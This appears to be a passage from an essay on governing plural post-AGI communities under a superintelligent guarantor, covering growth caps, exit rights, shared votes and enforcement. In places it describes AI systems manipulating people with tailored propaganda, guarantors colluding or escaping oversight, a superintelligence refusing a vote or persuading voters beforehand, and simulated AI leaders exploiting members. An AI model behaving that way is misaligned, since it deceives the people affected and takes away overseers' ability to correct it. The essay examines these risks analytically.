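The merging community might gain power just by being more productive. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of all resources and grows by 10 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 2 percent. After *t* years its share is 1.1^*t* / (1.1^*t* + 99 × 1.02^*t*). Its share is about 31 percent after 50 years, passes half in year 61, and reaches about 95 percent after 100 years.

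Whether this takes anything from outsiders depends on whether people can make more of the resources in question. If both sides grow by making new things, everyone else has about seven times as much after a century as they started with. They have lost relative power, but they can still buy what they could before. If the total is fixed, as it is for land on Earth or galaxies within reach, everyone else's share falls from 99 percent to 5 percent. A real economy contains both kinds of resource, and a community that has grown rich by making new things can outbid everyone else for the resources that are fixed.

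The guarantor could cap the community's share at, say, 10 percent, which the community would reach in about year 32. The table shows two versions of the cap, both starting from a total of 100 units.

| Rule | Community's share after 50 years | Share after 100 years | Community's resources after 100 years | Everyone else's after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 31% | 95% | 13,800 | 720 |
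| Growth above the cap forbidden | 10% | 10% | 80 | 720 |
| Growth above the cap handed over | 10% | 10% | 140 | 1,220 |

A cap that forbids the extra growth leaves the community with less than 1 percent of what it would have had and makes outsiders no richer. Both sides do better if the community keeps growing and hands over the surplus, about 72 percent of its growth each year. The members might well resent this, but a community that loses so much under a cap also has a strong reason to evade it. A cap only on land, energy and other things in fixed supply would protect much of what outsiders care about and take less from the members, but it would limit the community's power less.

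To enforce any cap, someone has to measure the community's resources, including computing power and factories it might prefer to hide, so inspectors would need access to a group that wants to be left alone. The community could also split into ten parts, each just under the limit. The guarantor would then have to treat offshoots that act together as one group, even though members have good reasons to want a right to split off. If outsiders keep joining, a fixed cap makes each member poorer, but a cap that rises with membership gives the community a reason to create new members.

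The cap also has to be set early. The example assumes constant growth rates, but growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, summarises an argument that an actor with more than half of all resources could then gain an ever larger share just by refusing to trade. A guarantor should therefore set the cap well below half and get the community's agreement before the merger, while the members still depend on everyone else. Even then, the guarantor may lack the power to enforce the cap later.

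### Ideas that cross borders

Nobody loses an option when a good argument changes their mind. But a nine-minute conversation with an AI system can already shift political opinions by several points, and Ramsahoye expects advanced AI to allow propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. If the fixed-creed community sent AI missionaries to every household in a neighbouring community, it could convert people who would have rejected the creed after a fair hearing. If it converted nearly everyone, people who wanted to live differently would have nowhere to go.

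Communities can defend themselves by closing their borders and filtering what comes in. Aggarwal, in his part of Ramsahoye's article, calls the result the "Symmetry Problem". A border that keeps foreign ideas out also traps members, silences dissent and stops a community from learning that it is wrong. Opening the border solves these problems but lets the most aggressive culture absorb the others. Either outcome can happen without anyone planning it. If communities that stay open keep disappearing, the survivors will be the ones that closed. Ramsahoye's example of what isolation can protect is the custom of burning widows in India, which the British East India Company banned. He also thinks the global contact that ends such customs may leave everyone with the same culture.

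Aggarwal argues that there is a way out only if defence can be selective, and considers this an open empirical question. Ramsahoye adds that defence must be reliably stronger than attack. If it is not, he would exclude expansionist cultures from the arrangement or even eliminate them, which would be a terrible thing to do in the name of diversity. Selective defence seems to need at least the following conditions:

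- **The filter judges methods, not conclusions.** It could block lies, disguised recruiters and messages designed around a person's fears, but let through a book that openly argues against the community's creed.

- **It stops messages and never people.** Members can always visit other communities and come back, whatever they may have heard there.

- **Each member can switch off their own filter.** If the leaders control it, they can use it against dissenters. The guarantor's own offers of exit should get through regardless.

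- **Defence stays cheaper than attack as technology improves.** Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of manipulative messages. If a neighbour's AI sends each member 10,000 a year, 100 still arrive, and ten times as many messages would mean 1,000.

The last condition looks the hardest to meet, because AI makes messages so easy to send. A guarantor could help by also regulating senders. It could require missionary AI systems to identify themselves and to stop when asked, and it could limit how often they approach anyone. A preacher who wanted to persuade people honestly would lose fairly little under these rules.

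### Outgrowing others in shared votes

Separate communities would still have to decide some things together, such as what the guarantor may forbid. Forethought suggests that the AI systems enforcing its few universal rules could adopt a new prohibition after everyone votes on it, and notes that who gets a vote matters.

A group can take over a shared vote by growing, without persuading anyone. The Amish more than double each generation. If a low-technology community began with 1 percent of the votes and doubled every generation while other populations stayed the same size, it would have a majority within seven generations. A merging community that could copy each of its members every month would go from the same starting share to a majority within seven months.

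Giving each community one vote would stop this, but it would reward groups for splitting. The guarantor could instead fix each community's votes at the founding. In the low-technology case, 128 people would then share each original vote after seven generations, which seems unfair to later members who never chose to be born into a large group. Requiring a majority of both people and communities would be better, since a group would have to both grow and split to win. Limiting what the vote can decide would help most. If no majority can dissolve another community or abolish the right to leave, outsiders have much less to fear from losing a vote.

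### Refusing protection

The low-technology community can endanger its neighbours by refusing technology that protects everyone, even though it seems the least likely to harm them. *Miller v. McDonald*, the dispute over New York's Amish schools, is a present-day example. The schools admit unvaccinated children because many Amish parents have religious objections to vaccines. The parents argued that a tiny population in remote communities poses far less risk than all the children in the state who go unvaccinated for medical reasons.

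The Second Circuit rejected this because disease spreads through clusters. If 1 percent of a state's children belong to a group that refuses vaccination and everyone else is vaccinated, coverage is 99 percent, well above the 95 percent that health officials aim for. But an infected visitor to one of the group's schools would meet only unvaccinated children. Nearly all Amish schoolchildren are unvaccinated, and the court cited recent outbreaks in Amish communities as evidence that isolation had not kept disease out. Legislators had also heard that officials traced 44 measles cases to one child with a religious exemption. Of these, 26 were students with religious exemptions and 18 were other people.

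The court listed tetanus among the diseases found in these communities, but tetanus does not spread between people, so refusing the vaccine endangers only the unvaccinated person. A guarantor concerned with spillovers could therefore require vaccination against measles but not tetanus, though it might require both to protect the children themselves.

In October 2026 the Amish asked the Supreme Court to hear their case again. They want an exemption only for themselves, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). In an earlier petition, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), they noted that 46 other states and the District of Columbia allowed religious exemptions. This suggests that New York could manage with one too, but the comparison is less reassuring now that the United States has lost its measles-elimination status, in November 2026. NPR's *Supreme Court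 rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Court refused a Maine father's emergency request to exempt his son. Two justices would have granted the request, and the refusal does not decide the Amish case.

New York's vaccination law applies only to children who attend school, so Amish parents could comply by teaching their children at home. They reply that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development. They also argue that vaccination is worse than an unwanted lesson because it is irreversible. Vaccination is irreversible, but it removes hardly any of a child's later options, while measles can kill the child.

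A superintelligence could probably find a gentler remedy. If it could protect every outsider, including those who cannot have today's vaccines, the community's refusal would no longer endanger outsiders. Until then, the community might accept quarantine during outbreaks in exchange for its exemption. The guarantor would still have to decide what it owes the community's children, but that question falls under minimum standards.

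Refusing inspection could be far more dangerous than refusing vaccines. Forethought discusses vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light, and cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. If triggering it is possible, no community can have a right to complete privacy, because a community that did so would destroy all the others too. Inspections could still be narrow, since a low-technology village with no large machines would need very little watching.

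### Taking people away

Some people who join a closed community leave behind others who needed them. A town may lose its only surgeon, or a father may move to a galaxy without AI and never see his daughter again. These losses are real, but they follow from any serious right to leave. In the earlier example of a commune, everyone else became much poorer when the productive half left, but that would hardly justify making anyone stay.

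A guarantor could separate what people owe from what others hope of them. Parents owe care to their young children, so the guarantor could require parents to wait or arrange for that care before they do something irreversible. The surgeon might owe a few months' notice, and an AI system could then take over the work. If the daughter is an adult, she has no claim that would let her stop her father. She could ask for time to say goodbye, or for him to leave a copy outside, as kh's proposal would allow. The copy might help the family a good deal if they can accept it as the same person.

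Many separate departures can also remove an option that no single departure would. Suppose an unmerged town of 4,000 people loses a tenth of its population to the merging community every decade, and births only replace deaths. After fifty years it has about 2,400 people and may struggle to keep its school and hospital. People who want an ordinary life among unmerged neighbours might then find it hard to live one there. The guarantor should not stop anyone from leaving, but it could help shrinking towns combine, or it could provide the services they can no longer support.

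### Do knowledge and grief count?

A mother may grieve for a son who merges with AI even if he visits every week. A believer may be distressed that people in other communities live in what they consider sin. Such distress is a spillover, an effect of a group's choice on people outside it. If it were enough to forbid a choice, no group could choose anything. Merging would grieve the low-technology community, and many people outside that community would be just as upset that its members go on dying of old age. Forbidding either choice would also grieve those who wanted to make it. Treating grief as a reason to forbid choices would give the most power to the most easily distressed people and revive the fights over indirect harm that Alexander's islands were supposed to end.

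Grief matters, but it does not by itself seem to take an option away. It can justify smaller duties, such as giving relatives notice, keeping a channel open for messages and letting people avoid news that upsets them, but it cannot justify a veto.

Outsiders are sometimes distressed because people inside a group are suffering. Forethought counts the creation of suffering on an enormous scale among the harms that one star system could impose on the rest, but the people who suffer live inside that system, and they have the strongest complaint. If a community tortured its members, outsiders would be right to be horrified, and the guarantor should step in for the members' sake, even if no outsider ever found out.

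Knowledge can change people's options more directly. A villager who learns that people elsewhere live for a thousand years gains an option, but can no longer accept ageing as something that happens to everyone. From then on, staying in the village means refusing treatment. The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* would spare people this, but would leave them no realistic way to exit. A guarantor could tell adults the basic facts and then let them decide how much more to hear, but it should not let anyone decide for the whole village.

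### Which of the three communities is easiest to confine?

| Route | Low-technology community | Fixed-creed community | Merging community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce resources | Land, if its families are large | Land and holy places | Potentially almost everything |
| Power | Very little | Refusal to compromise | Very large if it grows fast |
| Persuasion | Little | Large if the creed seeks converts | Large, because success attracts people |
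| Shared votes | Slow growth through births | Slow growth through births | Very fast if it can copy members |
| Refused protection | Disease | Depends on the creed | Little, unless it refuses inspection |
| Lost people | Few | Some | Many, perhaps permanently |

**The low-technology community** makes the choice whose effects are easiest to confine. It gives up most of the means of dominating anyone, and a capable guarantor can protect outsiders from the diseases it spreads. In the long run, it would affect outsiders mainly through population growth, and the guarantor would have generations to respond.

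**The fixed-creed community** comes next, but its position depends heavily on what the creed requires. A creed that requires only worship at home might affect outsiders less than a ban on vaccines does. One that requires followers to convert the world, or forbids them ever to share a holy city, would be much harder to contain, because the community could not soften it after a conflict began. A guarantor should read the creed before the community locks it in, and refuse to enforce any clause that places demands on outsiders.

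**The merging community** is the hardest to confine, even if its members are peaceful and demand nothing from others. Growth alone could give it most of the world's resources within a century, and its success would press others to merge to keep up. It could become easier to confine than an aggressive creed if it accepted a cap on its growth, regular inspection and a limit on copying. But its members would have to accept these terms before merging, because the merged mind may not consider itself bound by promises they made as separate people.

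## Who would enforce the arrangement, and could anyone leave or change it?

Caps on growth, inspections and a protected right to leave all need an enforcer stronger than any community, including a merged one that has become very rich. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if an authority can override every group that tries to trap its members, nobody can exit from that authority. Someone who leaves the fixed-creed community for another one still lives under the same authority.

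The survey treats this as probably not fatal, because ordinary states already stand above the groups within them. But citizens can usually emigrate, and a state depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. No one could move beyond the reach of a superintelligence that guards every community, and it wouldn't depend on people to carry out its orders. The methods that could preserve a community's creed for millions of years could preserve the superintelligence's mandate just as well. The framework would then be locked in globally, even though each community's own lock-in was local.

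Some commitment of this kind may be unavoidable, since a rule against permanent rules seems to need to be permanent itself. If people have to lock something in, the survey favors a framework that leaves the most options open, because they can still correct mistakes they make within it. That is a fair reason to choose this lock-in over others, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks the framework itself is a mistake.

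### Is the framework neutral?

Nozick's work suggests replying to such a person that the framework may bind everyone because it favors no way of life over another. In his later writing he held that societies may make only one layer of ethics mandatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that this layer, the "ethics of respect", consists of negative rights, which are rights against interference. He had argued earlier, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that a rule is not biased merely because some people lose more by it than others, and that a critic who calls it biased has to show that it lacks an independent justification.

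Nozick calls utopians "missionary" if they hope to persuade the whole world to live in one way, and "imperialistic" if they would force it to. Missionaries can accept the framework because they want willing converts, but imperialists will oppose it for as long as anyone disagrees with them. Imperialists need not be power-hungry. Nozick describes someone who believes that one pattern of life is best for everybody, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that nothing can cure their corruption. Such a person concludes that somebody must impose the pattern forever. If the fixed-creed community thought this way, it would see the framework as abandoning most of humanity.

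Bader argues that the framework is still neutral in one respect, because it bans imperialist conduct but not imperialist communities, whose members can live by their own principles among themselves. Everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be fulfilled together, but their wishes about other people's communities cannot, since two groups that each want to rule the world cannot both succeed. Anyone looking for the world that is best for each person therefore has to set such wishes aside, and this conclusion does not depend on a moral premise about rights.

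The argument works against imperialists, but it sets aside every wish about other people's communities, including that of someone who cannot bear the torture of strangers in one of them. Bader also accepts that people can choose their association but never the "meta-association" above it, so anyone who would prefer a different meta-association has to live under this one.

Neutrality of this kind also supports only a framework with very few restrictions. Bader points out that any restriction on what communities may be like keeps some people from having the community they consider ideal. Nozick likewise forbids compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people who start a community. A guarantor that made candidates wait several months before modifying their minds would break his rules. It would have to defend its minimum standards as right, or at least as necessary, rather than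 as neutral.

It is unclear how many people would resist. Borders speculates in *Subversive Innovation* that most people who care about politics are imperialistic utopians, though he bases this on his impression of the news media. Ramsahoye is more hopeful. He thinks expansionist cultures might accept the framework as a bargain, because a secure territory is better than nothing, but adds that they might sign only to survive until they were stronger. A guarantor could welcome their agreement but should not depend on it.

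### One guarantor with a narrow mandate

The simplest enforcer would be a single superintelligence with two duties, stopping attacks between communities and helping anyone who asks to leave get out. It would have no rivals to race against, and no community could play one protector off against another.

The guarantor's likely failures are capture and error. Whoever writes or updates its mandate could use the guarantor to rule, and no other power could stop them. Even if its builders are honest, the guarantor could make mistakes, because a narrow mandate still needs interpretation. It would have to decide whether an AI missionary that targets a person's fears is an attack, or whether one dissenting thought in a joined mind is a request to leave.

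People normally catch such errors by watching the authorities and correcting them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works only if the watchers are roughly as capable as the authorities. Openness helps if an oversight body can evaluate what it sees, and officials accept correction partly because refusing would have consequences. Human judges might follow a superintelligence's explanation for breaking up a community but be unable to tell whether it left something out. The paper concludes that the problem persists even if the AI is aligned.

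The threat of exit would not restrain it either. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, analyse groups whose members share a cost and hand decisions to a leader. The leader can exploit a member for private gain, but the member may notice and leave, which raises everyone else's share of the cost, including the leader's. In a large group, one departure hardly changes that share. If the group's fixed cost is κ per round, the leader gains *d* per round from exploiting one member, α is the chance that this member then leaves, δ is the chance that the arrangement continues after each round, and members are bound for *L* rounds at a time, then exit protects members only in groups of size *m* where

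*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L* / (*d*(1 − δ^*L*)).

Suppose the shared cost is 100, exploiting one member brings in 10, the victim leaves half the time, and the arrangement has a 95 percent chance of continuing after each round. If members can leave after every round, the threat of exit protects groups of up to ten. If they are bound for ten rounds, it protects groups of up to three, and if they are bound for fifty, it protects nobody. A guarantor is an extreme case because its group includes everyone and its term may never end. The model leaves out mass departures, audits and reputation, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say can restrain larger groups, and a guarantor would need some restraint of that sort because the threat of exit would not be enough.

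### Several powers that check one another

One alternative is to have no supreme guarantor. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think societies hold together by settling conflicts between people who will go on disagreeing, and they reject the idea that a society is a group with some deep shared goal. A 2025 paper by Leibo and colleagues compares society to a polychrome quilt and recommends polycentric governance of AI. If people will never agree on what a guarantor should want, their disagreement is a reason not to rely on a single one.

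In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, imagines many local AI systems modelled on the *kami* of Shinto, spirits that each care for one river or forest and have no ambition to manage the next. Builders would have to keep each system within similar limits through caps on resources, expiry dates, pacts against expansion, and a fresh democratic vote before it takes on a new task. The systems would agree on common rules, and a higher level would step in only if a lower one could not cope. People would belong to several overlapping communities, so no single system would govern anyone's whole life.

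Several guarantors are safer than one if their failures are independent. Suppose each guarantor has a 1 percent chance of failing in any century. A single guarantor would have about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 years. If five guarantors decide by majority, and the others repair any that fail before the next century, the chance that at least three fail in the same century during that period is only about 0.1 percent. But if a shared flaw also has a 0.5 percent chance per century of corrupting all five, the total risk rises to about 39 percent. Systems that came from the same company, or learned from the same data, might well share flaws.

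Majority voting protects stored data partly because the copies do not communicate with one another, but guarantors would, so they could collude. Five powers might agree to divide the communities among themselves and return anyone who fled from one territory to another. They could also fight, and a war between superintelligences might destroy the communities they were meant to protect. A milder failure is paralysis. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against its allies, and a guarantor might similarly shield a community loyal to it.

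Some early evidence suggests that a balance of power among AI systems would keep shifting. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations in which 30 AI agents could govern themselves or join groups under a leader. Several centres of power formed repeatedly but kept changing, as agents crowded into large groups to save money, leaders exploited them, and the victims left and regrouped. The larger of the two models tested, GPT-6 Sol, began exploiting members more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna in the same situations. These were small games about fees, so they are weak evidence of how guarantors would behave. Still, such cycles are tolerable only if people can recover from the bad phases, and a member whom an abusive power had permanently altered would gain nothing when the next power took over.

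A superintelligence would make monitoring very cheap, which may also encourage centralisation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which members of Chilean fisheries often all joined one group when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more groups, which were much smaller.

### Making respect for borders pay

Communities might also leave one another alone because attacking isn't worth it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gathers several proposals of this kind. They all depend on AI making everyone so rich that a larger share matters little, AI negotiators making deals easy to find and enforce, and defence taking fewer resources than attack.

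Suppose a community has 100 units of resources and can try to seize 100 more from a neighbour, with a 60 percent chance of winning. If it fails, it loses everything. Each extra unit matters less to it the more it has, so that the value of its resources is their square root. Keeping the peace is then worth 10 and attacking about 8.5, so it keeps the peace. A community that values every unit equally would attack, because attacking gives it an expected 120 units and peace gives it 100. If a new weapon raises the chance of winning to 75 percent, attacking becomes worth about 10.6 to the first community, so it attacks too, although its values have not changed.

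That is the expected failure, because incentives protect borders only as long as those incentives last. A community could also change its own incentives by adopting a creed of endless expansion. One reply is that such groups would still prefer trade to a costly war, but according to the survey this is only partly right. Once an expansionist group has used up all the idle space and materials, further growth has to come from what other people are using, and there is little left to trade. Status and holy places also stay scarce however rich everyone becomes.

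Even stable incentives would do little for members who want to leave. A neighbour who benefits from peace has no reason to upset it to help Meliha, who hates her village and has never heard of another. Neighbours may even gain from sending people back. The US Constitution of 1787 required free states to hand over people who had escaped from slavery, as part of the bargain that united the states. Money cannot fully make up for being unable to leave. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a class of autonomy rights that no transfer of wealth can represent, so a market has to track the rights themselves. If leaving a community is such a right, paying someone who cannot leave does not replace letting them go.

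The three kinds of enforcement are therefore better at different jobs. Incentives could keep most borders peaceful most of the time, leaving less for an enforcer to do. Several independently built guarantors could handle the rest, and the number that must agree would depend on the action. Any one guarantor should be able to bring out an adult who asks to leave, since the request is fairly easy to verify and the person can usually go back. Forcing a change on a whole community should require the agreement of most guarantors. The guarantors could still all collude, but one corrupt guarantor could not close the exits or rule alone.

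### What may the guarantor forbid inside a community?

Kukathas, who starts from toleration, would let the guarantor enforce almost no minimum standards beyond bans on slavery and physical coercion. Kymlicka, who starts from autonomy, argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need to be able to question and revise their idea of a good life because they may be wrong about it. He therefore supports "external protections", which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, such as limits on outsiders buying its land. He rejects "internal restrictions", which stop members from questioning the group's own traditions. A creed that no member may ever revise is a very clear example of an internal restriction.

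But Kymlicka treats what is unjust and who may stop it as separate questions. He compares self-governing national minorities to foreign countries. Outsiders may criticise them, support reformers among them and offer incentives, but should generally use force only against gross and systematic abuses such as slavery or mass torture. In practice, this brings him closer to Kukathas than their theories suggest. His caution seems to apply even more strongly to a superintelligence, because many communities would see it as more foreign than any human government.

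In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposes that the group and the state share authority over a person's life, because she thinks neither should have all of it. In a divorce, for example, a religious court might decide whether the couple are still married under religious law, while a state court divides the property. A member whom one authority fails can turn to the other at agreed points. Shachar expects groups that risk losing authority over vulnerable members to treat them better.

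Dividing authority would suit the low-technology community quite well. It could keep control of its machines and farms while an outside court heard complaints about violence. The fixed-creed community could divide authority too, but it could not respond to the incentive to reform, because its AI judge would give the same rulings however many members went elsewhere. Shared authority would protect the members who used the outside court, but those who did not dare to use it would have no prospect of reform. For the merging community, it is hard to say what the two authorities would divide, since one member's memory may be another's too.

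Under Shachar's scheme, someone must also decide who has authority over which matters. If a guarantor makes that decision, it has final authority over every matter, even if it uses that power with restraint.

### Beings who can never ask to leave

Theories based on toleration, autonomy and shared authority are all about the members of a community. An animal cannot acquiesce in a community's rules, revise its idea of a good life or choose between courts. Some digital minds could be in the same position, if they can suffer but their makers gave them no way to communicate or no capacity to want anything different from what they have.

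The AGI-free galaxy is the hardest version of this case, because kh would not let anyone intervene there, even to stop torture. Its settlers would start on a planet like ours, where people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. At that rate, one such planet would kill more than 80 quadrillion animals in a million years, many of them after lives spent in factory farms.

kh's reason for non-intervention deserves some weight. The settlers want a world where human beings make their own decisions and mistakes, and an AI system that supervised their morals would end that. Their descendants might also abolish such cruelty themselves, as earlier reformers abolished legal slavery in one country after another.

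The case against is stronger. The settlers agreed to live without help, but their agreement cannot cover victims who never agreed. The guarantor would also share responsibility, because it carried the settlers there and, by keeping everyone else out, would prevent a rescue that others might have attempted. The galaxy would already contain a superintelligence, since one has to enforce the ban on AI, so forbidding torture would add to that system's task without introducing AI to a world that had none. All the harm from waiting for the settlers to reform would fall on the victims.

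A moderate rule would require settlers to accept a short list of forbidden cruelties before they leave. Settlers would then know in advance what the guarantor might do, and the guarantor could not invent new offences later. The rule would not satisfy people who think all animal farming is wrong, or settlers who want no supervision.

Digital minds are harder to protect, because one locked building could hold more of them than a country has people. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that to prevent anyone from building minds designed never to want to leave, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of minds people may create, and somebody would have to decide which designs were acceptable.

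### What each protection requires

Every standard the guarantor enforces has to come with some power to find violations and stop them.

| Protection | What the guarantor has to inspect | What it has to be able to force |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on other communities | Weapons and large machines | Disarmament |
| A way out for adults who ask | Calls for help | The person's release |
| Knowledge of other ways to live | Whether its messages arrive | Delivery of the messages |
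| Protection for children | Schools, clinics and perhaps homes | Changes in how adults raise them |
| No torture of animals | Farms and laboratories | New methods or closure |
| No digital minds made to suffer | Every large computer | Access to the machines and the minds on them |
| No minds built never to leave | Designs for new minds | A veto over who comes into existence |

A guarantor with all the powers in the table would know more about its subjects than any past government, and could do more to them. It would also make mistakes. Suppose one large computer in a thousand runs minds that suffer, and an inspection flags 99 percent of these but also 1 percent of the others. If the guarantor inspected a million computers, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 that run suffering minds, along with 9,990 that don't. If it raided every flagged computer, about ten of every eleven raids would violate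 the privacy of a community that had done nothing wrong. Further checks before each raid would reduce the number of wrongful raids, but would also give the guilty more time to hide.

Better inspection could limit the damage. A sealed AI inspector might examine a computer, report only whether it found a listed violation, and delete everything else. Neighbouring communities could help choose the inspector, so that its owners would have less chance to spy through it. These measures would not reduce a guarantor's power to coerce, though. If it can close a farm by force, it can also close a church, and only its mandate and the other guarantors would stop it.

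A guarantor should therefore add a protection only if the harm it prevents is worse than the danger of the power needed to enforce it. A ban on torture seems to pass this test, even when the victims are animals, because inspectors can recognise torture and most communities would lose little by giving it up. A rule that every member must lead an autonomous life would fail, because the guarantor would have to examine people's reasons for their beliefs. Ramsahoye would even let outsiders dismantle a regime that traps its members, provided they use targeted, non-violent means. First giving members a way out would usually show whether the regime needed dismantling, at least if they are still able to want to leave.

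### Changing the framework

The list of protections will contain errors, so people need a way to revise it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the case for democracy largely survives transformative AI and space settlement, partly because democratic institutions can still correct mistakes and accommodate reasonable disagreement. But if Borders is even roughly right about how many people would impose their own pattern on everyone, a simple majority might vote to abolish the right to leave.

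Constitutions usually deal with this danger by making amendment difficult. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that the framework could likewise be hard to change without being permanent, so that even the rule against permanent rules would be open to revision. According to the survey, though, this only softens the problem, because a rule that is hard enough to change is effectively locked in.

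Requiring a supermajority protects people from a new majority, but it also lets a minority stop them from correcting an old mistake. The community that starts with 1 percent of the votes and doubles every generation has a majority after seven generations. If amendments need three quarters of the votes, it can't pass one alone until nine generations have passed, but it can block everyone else's after six.

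People can sometimes reach such a threshold. Tang reports that 447 Taiwanese citizens, selected to reflect the population, discussed fake investment advertisements in groups of about ten and agreed on measures with over 85 percent support across party lines. The legislature passed amendments within months. Agreement on minimum standards for religious communities would be much harder to reach, because those standards could forbid practices that a religion requires.

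The alternative is an expiry date, which MacAskill recommends for major new institutions in *How to make the future better*. His example is Intelsat, the US-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Communities might accept a guarantor more readily if they knew its mandate would come up for renewal.

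A lapse would be far more dangerous here. If the Intelsat agreements had run out, countries would have had to arrange their telephone calls some other way. If the guarantor's whole mandate ran out, every border would be undefended on the same day, and groups that expected to win the resulting struggle would vote against renewal. It would be safer to set separate rules for when each protection ends. The ban on attacks and the right to leave could stay in force until a supermajority changed them, while each further power of inspection ended after, say, twenty years unless people renewed it. The inspection powers would then tend to shrink as support for them faded, without affecting the right to leave.

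All of this assumes that the guarantor obeys the vote. A superintelligence that believed the voters were wrong could refuse, or could persuade them before they voted. If there are several guarantors, the others might be able to enforce an expiry date against one that ignored it. With a single guarantor, its obedience depends on whether its builders made it accept correction before it became too powerful for anyone to overrule.

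### Can a community leave the framework?

The European Union lets any member country withdraw under Article 50 of its founding treaty. The other members can bargain over the terms, but they cannot refuse. Membership ends two years after the country gives notice, unless all sides agree to a longer period. The United Kingdom voted to leave in June 2016 by 52 percent to 48, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020.

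Britain's departure from the European Union also took a right away from individuals. British citizens who had not already moved, including the many who had voted to stay, lost the freedom to live and work in nearly all of the remaining member countries. If a community could withdraw from the guarantor's framework in the same way, it could cancel its members' right to leave by majority vote, and protecting that right is the framework's main purpose.

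The two kinds of exit therefore need different rules. A community could be free to leave the framework's shared votes, trade agreements and common projects, much as the United Kingdom left the European Union's. But it should not be able to put its members beyond the reach of a guarantor that will bring them out if they ask. A group of adults who all wanted to go beyond anyone's help would be giving up only their own protection, so their consent might justify an exception, but only until one of them changed their mind or had a child.
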